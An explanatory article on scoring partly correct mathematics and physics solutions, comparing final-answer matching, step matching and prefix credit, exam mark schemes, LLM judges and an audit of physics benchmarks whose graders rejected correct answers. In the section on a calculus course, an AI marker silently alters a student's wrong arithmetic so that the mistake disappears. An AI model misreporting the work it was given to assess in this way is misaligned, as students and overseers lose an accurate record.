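# Scoring partly correct multi-step solutions: final-answer matching, prefix credit and their biases

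## What a partly correct solution is, and three ways to score it

A worked solution in mathematics or physics is a chain of steps in which the solver picks a law, applies it to the situation, combines the results and calculates an answer. A solution is partly correct when some steps are correct and others are not, or when every step is correct but the solver stops before the end. To turn such work into a number, teachers, olympiad juries and researchers who test artificial intelligence need a scoring rule, a fixed way of deciding which parts earn credit. The choice of rule hardly matters for a one-step question, but two reasonable rules can rank the same pair of six-step solutions in opposite orders.

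Most rules compare the submitted work with a reference solution, the worked solution supplied with a problem. Final-answer matching compares only the last line, while step matching compares every formula. Prefix credit also compares formulas, but gives credit for everything in the reference solution that comes before a match. All three suit automatic marking, which researchers need because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write derivations far faster than people can read them.

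### What the score is for

Researchers use scores to rank models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and the ranking can change with the scoring rule. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on olympiad-level physics problems and scored final answers and process separately. To score process, three LLM judges (language models asked to mark solutions) split each response into its key steps and graded every step 1, 0.5 or 0. Grok-4.2 led on final answers, with 33.7% against 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.6 led on process, with 49.6 against 47.6. The process lead is weak evidence because Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the three judges.

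*PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal without an LLM judge, using a program that compares formulas. Grok-4 scored slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on final answers (23.34% vs. 23.99%) but much higher on steps (47.29% vs. 41.19%).

A score can also help locate an error. Xu and colleagues object that grading only the final answer leaves the source of a model's error unclear. Zhao and colleagues looked for the first incorrect step in each solution and sorted these steps into seven kinds. The most common kinds, which could not have been identified from final-answer grades, were mistaken conditions or assumptions, errors in derivation or calculation, and misunderstandings of the physical process.

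In training, the score acts on the model itself. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to one problem, a checker scores each of them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, give the usual arithmetic. If response i has score rᵢ, its "advantage" is

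Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean and standard deviation run over the responses to the same problem. A positive advantage reinforces a response and a negative one discourages it. When all the responses have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

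With final-answer matching, this happens whenever every attempt fails, which is common on hard problems. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that step scores would provide a richer training signal. On the problems they classed as hard, the best model working from text alone, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, got 21.99% of final answers right but scored 50.28% on steps. They left the training experiment to future work, so their argument relies on the size of the gap between these scores.

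Another drawback of giving each response a single score is that its good and bad steps all receive the same reward. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured this in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In solutions with a right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have been rewarded. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have been penalized.

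### The three rules

Final-answer matching scores only the final answer, giving full marks if it equals the reference answer and zero otherwise. The checker, often a short program, extracts the answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference.

Step matching scores a submission by the fraction of the reference solution's formulas that it contains in equivalent form. A submission that matches m of the n formulas scores m/n. Anything else the student wrote does not affect the score, even if it is wrong.

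Checking whether two equations are equivalent requires a test, because one physical law can be written in many forms. The force between two charges is kQq/r² in one textbook and Qq/(4πε₀r²) in another. Zhao and colleagues first replace constants such as k with a standard expression. Their program then picks one variable at random as the unknown, gives the others random values between 2 and 20, solves both equations and compares the results to within about one part in a million. It makes up to 40 attempts, must find solutions in at least ten of them, and rejects the pair after a single disagreement. For example, v² = 2aL relates the speed v of a body that starts from rest to its acceleration a and the distance L. The form a = v²/(2L) agrees with it every time. The mistaken v² = aL fails at once, because with a = 5 and L = 4 it gives v² = 20 instead of 40.

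Prefix credit uses the same matches. If the last matched formula is k-th in the reference solution, the score is k/n, whether or not the submission contains the k − 1 formulas before it. This is sensible insofar as competent people skip steps. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), an account of an AI system's work on the International Physics Olympiad, notes that olympiad marking schemes give points for many small steps, and that essentially correct solutions sometimes omit minor ones. The human markers in that project did not deduct points for a gap that an expert could easily fill, whereas prefix credit ignores every gap before the last matched formula, however large.

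Some school marking comes close to prefix credit. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 student answers from high-school mathematics exams with cumulative scoring. In this scheme, a note such as "3 points" beside a line of the reference solution means that a student with everything right up to that line has 3 points, and the final score is the highest total the student reaches. An examiner has to be satisfied with the earlier lines before awarding the 3 points, whereas under prefix credit nobody checks those lines.

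Other rules are stricter. Ancestor credit extends credit from a matched formula only to the formulas it follows from, and first-error credit counts the student's own steps before the first wrong one.

### A block on a ramp

A block starts from rest and slides down a rough ramp of length L, which stands on a table of height H. A short smooth bend at the foot of the ramp turns the block without slowing it, so that it leaves the table horizontally. How far from the edge of the table, measured along the floor, does it land? The ramp makes an angle θ with the horizontal, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The reference solution has six formulas:

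- F1: a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ), the acceleration down the ramp
- F2: v² = 2aL, the speed at the bottom
- F3: v² = 2gL(sin θ − μ cos θ), from F1 and F2
- F4: H = ½gt², the time t of the fall
- F5: d = vt, the horizontal distance
- F6: d = 2√(HL(sin θ − μ cos θ)), the answer

Let g = 10 m/s², L = 1.25 m, H = 0.8 m, sin θ = 0.6, cos θ = 0.8 and μ = 0.3. Then a is 3.6 m/s², v is 3 m/s, t is 0.4 s and d is 1.2 m.

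Five students hand in the following.

- "Bare formula": the student writes d = vt, works out neither v nor t, and guesses 2 m.
- "Missing friction": the student takes a = g sin θ and does everything else properly, which leads to about 1.55 m.
- "Other route": the student finds v² from energy, setting the kinetic energy at the bottom equal to the potential energy lost minus the work done against friction. The student then uses the equation of the falling block's path, H = gd²/(2v²), and reaches 1.2 m.
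- "Other route, unfinished": the student does the same but stops at H = gd²/(2v²), without solving for d.
- "Cancelling errors": the student has F1 right, then writes v² = aL and H = ¼gt², both wrong, followed by d = vt. The first mistake halves v² and the other doubles t², so their product is unchanged and the answer is again 1.2 m.

| Solution | Formulas matched | Final-answer matching | Step matching | Prefix credit |
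|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare formula | F5 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Missing friction | F2, F4, F5 | 0 | 3/6 | 5/6 |
| Other route | F3, F6 | 1 | 2/6 | 6/6 |
| Other route, unfinished | F3 | 0 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| Cancelling errors | F1, F5, F6 | 1 | 3/6 | 6/6 |

The 5/6 for "bare formula" is the oddest number in the table. The formula d = vt appears in almost any problem about a thrown or falling object, and a student can write it down without reading the part about the ramp. The formula is fifth in the reference solution, so prefix credit also counts the four formulas before it. "Missing friction" gets the same 5/6, which includes credit for F1, the one formula the student got wrong.

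Final-answer matching gives both solutions zero, although one student solved the problem with a single mistake and the other hardly began. School examiners often penalize the mistake less by applying follow-through, the convention that later steps still earn their marks when they correctly use an earlier wrong result.

"Other route" contains no mistakes, but step matching gives it 2/6, less than "missing friction", because its path equation combines F4 and F5 into one line that is equivalent to neither, and its energy argument bypasses F1 and F2. The unfinished version scores worse. It is one line of algebra from the answer, but it ties with "bare formula" under step matching and scores below it under prefix credit.

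Every rule scores the "cancelling errors" solution generously. Final-answer matching gives it full marks despite two false equations. Step matching gives it 3/6, more than the faultless "other route" receives. Prefix credit reaches 6/6 by adding F2, F3 and F4, although the student replaced F2 and F4 with wrong formulas.

These differences also affect training. If the five solutions were responses from one model, the advantage formula would give "other route" and "cancelling errors" +1.22 each under final-answer matching, and the other three −0.82 each. With step matching, "missing friction" and "cancelling errors" get +1.12 each, while "other route" gets zero because its score, 2/6, equals the group's average. With prefix credit, "bare formula" gets zero because its score equals the average of 5/6. Only "other route, unfinished" gets a negative value, −1.83, although it contains no error.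 Five invented solutions cannot show how often this would happen, but they do show that a finer scale alone does not make a reward better.

### Two meanings of "strict"

"Strict matching" can mean final-answer matching, which checks only the answer, or step matching, which checks the route. Zhao and colleagues mean step matching when they write that strict matching misses correct outcomes from alternative derivations. Their criticism does not apply to final-answer matching, which gives "other route" full marks.

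Final-answer matching gives no credit to a solution that goes wrong only at the end. If a student derives F1 to F6 correctly and then writes 12 m instead of 1.2 m, final-answer matching gives 0 and step matching gives 6/6. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that reason accurately and then round wrongly or copy the wrong option from a multiple-choice list. It also describes the reverse failure, a right answer from wrong reasoning, which final-answer matching cannot detect.

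A program can also reject a right answer because it is written in an unusual form. The landing distance could appear as 1.2 m, 6/5 m or 120 cm, and the program has to recognise all of them. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that rule-based checkers may reject, including some with only an extra space, as in "2 x", or a plus sign before an infinity symbol. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports a test where a program accepted 247 of 248 correct inputs. It rejected 90 − (25)/(2)π because the reference answer had the same fraction in ordinary typeset form. The failure rate was low, but 201 of the inputs were the reference answers themselves.

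Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found much larger numbers with a harsher test. Xin rewrote known answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran them through four widely used checkers, which are used both to mark benchmarks and to provide training rewards. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two configurations of the same software library accepted 53.8% and 79.9%. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough for a rejection. Xin does not estimate how many marks real models lose this way, because these variants do not appear in equal proportions in their answers.

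Evidence from real responses supports this. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. They also cite tests in which rule-based checkers were almost always right when they accepted a mathematical answer, but accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

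Step matching has this problem too, because every formula has to pass an equality test. Zhao and colleagues list integrals and vector notation among the things their program sometimes misreads, and some expressions are equivalent only in the context of the problem. Step matching's distinctive fault is that the score depends on which correct derivation the reference solution uses. If the reference for the ramp problem had used energy, it might have consisted of F3, H = gd²/(2v²) and F6. "Other route" would then score 3/3 and its unfinished version 2/3, while a student who reproduced F1 to F6 line by line would score only 2/3. Zhao and colleagues call a demand for every reference formula "overly rigid".

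One remedy is to supply more than one reference solution. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) does this for StepSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its process score combines a comparison of steps with an LLM judge's assessment of the whole solution, and uses the best result over the available references. Experts found a second, substantially different solution for 72 of the problems and a third for 14. The other 211 have a single reference, so a valid solution that takes a different route can still lose credit.

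It is less clear how often this matters in ordinary school work. Mao and colleagues reviewed 64 answers on which an LLM judge and the human marker differed by at least two points, and none fit their category for valid methods missing from the marking scheme. But the exams covered only 14 problems, and the review would have missed answers whose method the judge and the marker both undervalued, because it looked only at disagreements.

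The alternative is to judge a solution by its own reasoning, which requires a human or machine reader. For this reason, Xu and colleagues had their LLM judges grade each model's own derivation. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical physics, accepts any valid derivation, but a correct final formula is not enough if the question also requires its derivation. The human markers in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) gave full credit to valid alternative methods if the solution showed enough reasoning, and zero where a model had forced a correct value out of flawed steps. By their standard, "other route" gets full credit and the 1.2 m in "cancelling errors" gets none. None of the three rules in the table puts "other route" ahead.

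## Written exams: method marks and follow-through

School examiners do put "other route" ahead. They mark the whole script against a marking scheme, which lists what earns each mark on a particular question. Like a reference solution, the scheme usually follows one expected approach. But examiners also have instructions for two cases that step matching handles badly: when a student makes a mistake and carries on sensibly, and when a student solves the problem another way.

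### How a marking scheme works

AQA, one of the boards that set A-levels (the school-leaving exams in England), labels each mark with a letter. M marks are for method and A marks are for accuracy. An A mark depends on the M mark, so an examiner who finds no valid method cannot give credit for the final answer. A B mark covers both method and accuracy and does not depend on any M mark. F stands for follow-through, also called "error carried forward".

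A six-mark question in AQA's *Mark Scheme* for a specimen mechanics paper combines method (M) marks, accuracy (A) marks and follow-through. In part (a), the student finds the centre of mass of a beam, earning one M mark for forming an equation and one A mark for the answer. In part (b), the student finds the upward forces at two supports, C and D. This part has one M mark for an equation using moments (force times distance) and three A marks, all with follow-through. In the model solution, the beam weighs 416.5 N, its centre of mass is 2.3 m from C, and the supports are 2.5 m apart. The force at D is therefore 416.5 × 2.3/2.5, or about 380 N, and C carries the remaining 33 N.

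Suppose a student sets up part (a) properly but makes an arithmetic error and gets 2.0 m. The forces then come out as about 330 N and 83 N. Both are wrong, but they would be correct for a beam with that centre of mass, so the student loses only the accuracy mark in part (a) and scores 5/6. However, AQA awards the follow-through marks only to students who have earned both M marks. A student who guesses 2.0 m and then writes exactly the same part (b) gets 1/6.

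Scotland's exam board, the SQA, has a different safeguard. Under *Mathematics of Mechanics* (2023), the marking instructions for that year's exam, examiners must keep marking after an error, but may give marks for the later working only if it is about as difficult as it would have been without the error. Otherwise, a student could benefit from a mistake that makes the rest of the question trivial. The SQA also asks for "positive marking", in which students earn marks for what they show and lose none for errors.

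The boards rely on the examiner's judgement when a student uses an unexpected method. AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2022) for a live mechanics paper tells examiners to credit any valid method and to ask a senior examiner if in doubt. OCR's *4761 Mark Scheme June 2018* (2018), from another English board, also requires examiners to mark alternative answers and unexpected approaches fairly.

### The ramp problem under a marking scheme

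Suppose a board gives one mark for each of the six formulas in the ramp problem, with follow-through. "Missing friction" loses the mark for F1, because a = g sin θ leaves out a force. F2, F4 and F5 are correct. The student's version of F3, v² = 2gL sin θ, is wrong but follows correctly from the wrong acceleration, so it earns its mark. The answer of 1.55 m also follows correctly, so the student scores 5/6 if the last mark allows follow-through.

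Exam boards often apply a stricter rule to the last mark. AQA has separate abbreviations for "correct answer only" and "correct solution only". Either rule would lower "missing friction" to 4/6. The two rules differ for "cancelling errors", which reaches the right answer through an incorrect solution.

| Solution | Last mark follows through | Last mark needs the right value | Last mark needs a correct solution |
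|---|---|---|---|
| Bare formula | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Missing friction | 5/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Other route | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Other route, unfinished | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Cancelling errors | 4/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 |

"Other route" now comes first in every column, and its unfinished version loses one mark for the missing line. "Bare formula" drops from 5/6 under prefix credit to 1/6.

The score for "missing friction" is still open to argument. If F1 were a method mark required before any follow-through, as in the beam question, the student would lose F3 and F6, and the score would fall to 3/6. An examiner applying SQA's test might also object that the algebra is easier without friction. So a script with one mistake can reasonably get anything from 3/6 to 5/6, depending on how the board wrote the scheme.

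### Right-or-wrong scoring and partial credit on the same scripts

Reading scripts this way takes time, and education researchers have asked how much the extra detail changes the results. May, Koskey and colleagues (2023), in *Examining How Using Dichotomous and Partial Credit Scoring Models Influence Sixth-Grade Mathematical...*, scored a problem-solving test for sixth-graders, who are about 11 or 12, in both ways. They analysed the scores with Rasch models, which place students and questions on a single scale. When answers are only right or wrong, the model gives the chance of a right answer as

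P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − δ))),

where β is the student's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one who is a unit above it has a 73% chance. The partial-credit version has a separate difficulty for each additional mark. On a question worth three marks, for example, it applies the same formula to the chance of getting 2 rather than 1, among students who get one or the other. Both versions estimate an ability for every student, so researchers can compare the two sets of estimates.

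The two sets correlated strongly, the demographic patterns were similar, and both models fitted about equally well. May and colleagues concluded that either method would suit this test. These results are good evidence for a total over many problems, where a slip on one question matters little, but weaker evidence about any single question. One method could also give everybody lower marks despite the strong correlation, because correlation measures whether students keep their relative positions.

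Schurgers (2023), in *Concept-Centric Summative Assessments That Remain Authentic while Reducing Grading Effort*, measured the loss in marks directly, on the final exam of an electrical circuits course with 279 students at the University of California, San Diego. Schurgers first wrote a conventional long problem and its marking scheme, then turned each item of the scheme into a short question with its own answer. One problem about the power supplied by a source became three parts: find a voltage, find the power, and find the power again after a change that should not affect it. Graders could give half credit for an answer with the wrong sign, and full credit on the third part if the answer matched the student's own answer to the second.

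Graders marked the redesigned questions twice, once from the full working and once from the final answers. Answer-only marking lowered scores by an average of 4.58% per question, or about 1.4 points on the 31-point exam. The most common difference was zero, but the standard deviation was 9.24%, and the largest loss was 2.5 points on questions worth between 5 and 7. A few students scored higher because they had guessed correctly or reached the right answer by a wrong approach. Answer-only marking, with software grouping the handwritten answers, took about 19 seconds per student per question, compared with 154 seconds for marking the full working.

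Some of the larger losses came from the lack of follow-through. In two questions a single mistake spoiled the answers to two parts, and students lost up to 1.75 points that a grader reading the working would have given them. In another question, which used complex numbers, the weaker students lost most through slips in arithmetic, which the course did not set out to test.

The ramp problem shows how much the redesign matters. As a single question with answer-only marking, the "missing friction" solution scores 0. If the question asks separately for a, v, t and d, the student gets only t right and scores 1/4, because the wrong acceleration makes the speed and the distance wrong too. If each part supplies the values it needs (a block leaves the table at 2 m/s and falls for 0.4 s; how far does it travel?), the student scores 3/4, but no longer has to work out that the speed at the bottom of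 the ramp is needed. Schurgers acknowledges this drawback, but points out that ordinary partial credit is also poor at rewarding a student who chooses the wrong approach to a long problem. The average loss of under 5% therefore applies to questions with easy numbers that an instructor has already split into parts, and can't be used to estimate how many marks students would lose under answer-only marking on an olympiad problem.

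### How far human markers agree

Partial credit also adds a source of error that answer-only marking mostly avoids, since two people can read the same working differently. Mao and colleagues had a second marker score 50 of their high-school answers without seeing the first marks. The two markers gave the same score on 82% of the answers and never differed by two points or more.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, found much less agreement at the University of California, Irvine. Two reviewers marked 171 answers from a calculus course with the same detailed scheme, and their scores matched exactly on only about 45%. Differences of several score levels were common. Differences in the answers and marking schemes may explain the gap between the two studies. The calculus answers came from a set chosen for its heavy algebra,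 and the schemes could award half points, which leaves more ways to disagree. The high-school exams used cumulative scoring, which fixed where credit stopped.

The marking scheme can affect a score more than the marker does. One student in the calculus course had to find the local maximum values of x/(x² + 9). The student made mistakes in the derivative, found x = 3 but missed x = −3, and never worked out the maximum. A teaching assistant (TA) using a scheme with a few broad levels gave 2 points. An AI marker gave 5, using a scheme with separate points for differentiating, finding the critical points, classifying them and reporting the value. Yu and colleagues regard both scores as defensible.

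### Language models as examiners

An LLM judge can read working quickly and, unlike a formula-matching program, can try to follow a mistake through, but it needs a mark scheme to do this well. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, physicists at University College London found that models became far less reliable when they were given only the total marks available, and the team dropped that condition.

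Even with the scheme, models from 2024 and early 2025 marked too generously. The team fitted straight lines relating the models' marks to human marks. The line for OpenAI's o1 started at 88% and rose by only about 0.1 points for every extra point from a human, so it predicts 88% for worthless work and 99% for perfect work. The line for o3, the best of that group, started at 31% and rose by about 0.7. In this round each model marked three solutions at once, which may have made their scores more similar. Later models, marking one solution at a time, inflated marks much less but still struggled to give partial credit for flawed or incomplete reasoning.

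Models marking an American discrete-mathematics exam had the opposite fault and were often harsher than the human graders. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six models mark 28 scripts on seven questions, using a "baseline" instruction that required explicit evidence and complete justification. They then added a "liberal" instruction, which told the models to credit valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation, but not to imagine missing reasoning.

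The liberal instruction brought all six models closer to the human marks. Across the models, the average error per question fell from 2.22–2.52 points to 1.87–2.11, and the average error on exam totals fell from 12.5–18.4 points to 8.0–13.8. The error on totals is still large, given that the human totals covered a range of about 30 points. The best models gave the same score as the human for a question only 22% of the time.

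Marks closer to the human ones did not always rank the students better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error on totals under the liberal instruction, but its correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. Claude Opus 4.7's error dropped by about five points, and its correlation barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. This would be expected if the instruction mostly made the models more generous to everyone. With 28 scripts, a difference between two correlations could easily be due to chance. Sapkota and Murshed wrote the liberal instruction after seeing that the baseline was too harsh on this exam, so it may help less on another one.

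#### Real students and imitation students

Mao and colleagues collected RealMath-Eval, a set of 224 high-school answers, to test whether LLM judges mark real students' work as well as they mark text written by models. For each real answer, the team asked one of seven smaller models to solve the same problem in the role of a high-school student. Human experts marked both the real answers and the imitations, and four LLM judges then tried to reproduce their scores.

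| Judge | Exact match, real students | Exact match, imitations | Off by 2+ points, real students | Off by 2+ points, imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

All four judges did worse on the real students, and none came near the 82% agreement between humans. Mao and colleagues think this is because people make more varied and less predictable mistakes. To measure this, they recorded the highest probability that a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave to any word or symbol in the next step of a faulty passage. The average was 0.33 for the imitations and 0.11 for the students. Untidy writing does not seem to be the main problem, because Gemini 3 Pro was still off by two points or more on 88.9% of 72 badly marked answers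 after the team rewrote them in textbook style. Their explanation is plausible, but a difference in averages does not show that unpredictable steps cause the marking errors.

The team reviewed the 64 large disagreements between Gemini 3 Pro and the human marker. In 26 of them, the two differed over how many marks to deduct for a mistake, and Gemini typically gave follow-through credit that the human refused. One student had to simplify a trigonometric function, find its value at 0, its period and where it increases, and then prove an inequality. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and did the rest with the wrong function. The human marker gave 2 marks out of 14. Gemini identified the mistake and classed it as major, but gave 11.

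An examiner with an AQA scheme might well have given a score between those. But cumulative scoring allows little follow-through, because credit stops at the first wrong line. The judge had found the error but then applied the wrong convention. In other cases it gave credit for work that was missing. A student who reached the correct area of a triangle without showing how the sides had been found, or why the triangle was unique, got 9 out of 14 from the expert and 14 from Gemini. Its explanation was that the student must have done the algebra, which is close to the assumption behind prefix credit.

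Mao and colleagues also tested an instruction called "Follow-Through First", which differs from the examiners' convention of that name. The judge was told to continue an unclear or unfinished answer in the direction the student seemed to be taking, then score only what the student had written. Gemini did slightly worse with this instruction. Its exact matches fell from 37.7% to 36.6%, and scores off by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 33.9%. The judge's own completion may have influenced its score, although the experiment does not test that. Showing the judges two marked answers to the same problem did not help much either, and Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini both stayed below 40% exact agreement.

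#### Marking a calculus course

The calculus system at Irvine ran at a much larger scale, on weekly work from nearly 800 students. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed each handwritten answer and then marked the transcript. For the harder quizzes it marked twice, once with a fixed list of points and once with a flexible scheme that allowed for unusual methods, and the student got the higher score. One correct but untidy solution to a question about an infinite series scored 2 out of 3 under the fixed scheme and 3 under the flexible one. The TA also gave it 3.

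Across 3,945 answers, the AI's scores averaged 0.40 points below the TAs' scores. Depending on the quiz, 68% to 86% of the AI's scores were within one point of the TAs'. The higher of the two schemes' scores agreed with the TAs better than either scheme's score alone, but since the AI tended to mark low, any rule that raised its marks would have produced part of that improvement.

Yu and colleagues also had more than twenty reviewers check 3,851 of the AI's evaluations, since a score can match a TA's and still be wrong. They judged 79.8% fully correct, 9.6% acceptable and 10.7% incorrect. Poor transcription caused many of the failures. In one test the model silently changed a student's "3 + 2 = 6" to "3 + 2 = 5", removing the mistake it was supposed to mark, and the team had to tell it not to correct anything. The reviewers also found that the AI repeatedly took too many points from valid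 methods that the scheme did not list, and gave too much credit to explanations that followed the expected steps with faulty reasoning. On the ramp problem, those tendencies would lower the score for "other route" and raise it for "cancelling errors". The TAs' marks remained official throughout, and the quizzes counted for only about 10% of the course grade.

### From marks to skills

A teacher may also want to know what other skills a correct answer implies the student has. *Atom Learning Model (ALM)* (Bogdan, 2026) describes a system that infers this by passing credit from a solved problem down to the skills it depends on. Bogdan's employer ran the system for seven weeks in two English secondary schools, where 373 children attempted its questions. Language models had divided the mathematics curriculum into 1,934 small skills, called atoms, and added 4,616 links from skills to the ones they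 depend on.

Each question comes with a diagram of its steps and the skill each step uses. An automatic marker judges the steps, and a separate program uses the diagram to work out follow-through, so a child who makes an early mistake and then applies the right method still gets credit for the method. The system then passes a smaller share of the credit for each skill to the skills it depends on. For example, a child who solves a pair of simultaneous equations also gains some credit for solving a single equation, substituting values and collecting like terms, and for the skills those depend on.

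This resembles ancestor credit, but the credit goes toward an estimate of what the child knows rather than a mark on the script. In this system, 62.4% of the information about children's prerequisite skills came through the links rather than from watching a child use the skill. A wrong link distorts every estimate that depends on it and can lead the system to give a child work that they are not ready for. Even a sensible link can mislead when there are two ways to solve a problem. If a ramp question is linked to v² = 2aL, a student who solves it using energy could get "other route" credit for that formula without having shown any knowledge of it.

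There is some evidence that the links carry real information. Bogdan replayed the seven weeks with the links attached to the wrong skills in twenty different arrangements, and the real links predicted the children's answers better every time. The predictions were also worse when credit was not passed down. But no teacher or examiner has checked the links, and nobody re-marked a sample of the 26,466 attempts to check the automatic marker's accuracy. Bogdan calculated the skill scores only at the end of the trial, so they never influenced which questions the children received.

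## Physics benchmarks re-marked by experts: correct answers rejected

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit, led from Yale University, in which experts reviewed answers that automatic markers had rejected on leading physics benchmarks. In most cases, either the marker had rejected a correct answer, or the fault lay in the question or its reference answer.

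The audit covered six benchmarks and used only final answers, even for PRISM-Physics, which also scores steps. It therefore shows how final-answer matching performs on difficult problems whose answers are often formulas.

### How the physicists chose and sorted the cases

Three of the benchmarks resemble ordinary coursework and competitions: UGPhysics (undergraduate problems), PHYBench (high school to olympiad) and PRISM-Physics (more advanced problems). Specialists wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level physics).

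For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers saw only questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt, according to the original marker. The model had up to five attempts at each PHYBench and HLE-Physics question, stopping once the marker accepted an answer, and one attempt at each PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics question. Of 502 questions, 250 went to review. The reviewers gave each case one of three labels:

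- Model error: the question and reference answer are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- Grader error: the question and reference answer are sound, and the marker rejected a correct answer.
- Benchmark error: the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the reference answer is wrong. This label takes precedence over the other two.

| Benchmark | Rejected questions | Grader error | Benchmark error | Model error |
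|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 48 | 26 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| Total | 250 | 95 | 143 | 12 |

Nearly all the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which rely on rule-based programs. UGPhysics backs up its program with an LLM judge, and the Yale team had replaced the original judge with a stronger model before the audit. If every answer the graders accepted was correct, the PRISM-Physics grader rejected 48 of 74 correct answers to sound questions (65%), while the UGPhysics grader rejected 3 of 81 (about 4%).

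The labels are not perfectly reliable. The reviewers were physics PhD students, who also saw a preliminary AI review. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and agreed on the label for 71%, and a third review settled the other 56. In 34 of these disagreements, one reviewer blamed the grader and the other blamed the question, so neither blamed the model. The finding that the model was rarely at fault is therefore more reliable than the exact split between grader and benchmark errors. However, the AI review may have pushed both reviewers toward the same label.

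### Scores before and after

After the audit, the team dropped the flawed questions from these four benchmarks and retested the models. The scores for GPT-5.6-Sol are averages over four attempts.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Most that dropping questions could give | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 17.6% | 94.6% |
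| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after are not strictly comparable. The questions are different, and the team marked the new answers to all four benchmarks with a single LLM judge, adapted from the one HLE-Physics already used. Dropping questions also favours the model, because the reviewers looked for flaws only where the marker had rejected its answer, so flawed questions stayed in if the marker had accepted it.

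The fourth column gives an upper limit on how much dropping questions could have raised the score, assuming that the model had scored zero on every dropped question. On PHYBench, dropping 13 questions could have added only four points, so nearly 60 points of the increase must have another cause. The new judge is the obvious candidate, although the model also answered the questions again, with different instructions. On UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, dropping questions could account for the whole increase.

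The reviewers' labels also support the high scores, so the scores don't depend only on the new judge being right. On PHYBench, the original program had accepted answers to 44 of the 87 sound questions, and the reviewers found correct answers to 40 more. That brings the total to 84, or 97%. The new judge accepted at least one of the four attempts on 95%. On PRISM-Physics, the reviewers found no model errors.

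In the other two benchmarks, the team instead repaired flawed questions where it could. It kept 49 of CMT-Benchmark's 50 questions, 29 of them repaired. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and since the same LLM judge marked the answers throughout, the repairs seem to be the reason. On CritPt, the ranking organisation Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% for the model on all 70 challenges. The official answers are not public, so the Yale experts worked out their own for 56 challenges. The model scored 82.6% on these before any repairs, and 87.5% on the 54 that remained afterwards. Even if it had failed all 14 challenges that the experts did not review, its score before repairs would be 66% on the full set. Without the official answers, nobody outside the CritPt project can tell how much of the gap comes from wrong reference answers and how much from the marker rejecting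 correct ones.

False rejections also affected the ranking of models. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led with 46.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol with 26.5%. After expert re-marking, all three scored between 87.6% and 90.2%, with GPT-5.6-Sol narrowly first. Part of the original gap may have come from how each model writes its formulas.

### How a program rejects a right answer

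In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls rest on a smooth surface, touching each other, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball sits on top. Each ball weighs P, and the solver has to find the tension T in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered T = P/(3√6), while the reference answer was T = √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives

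P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18.

Both are about 0.136P, but the program gave the answer zero.

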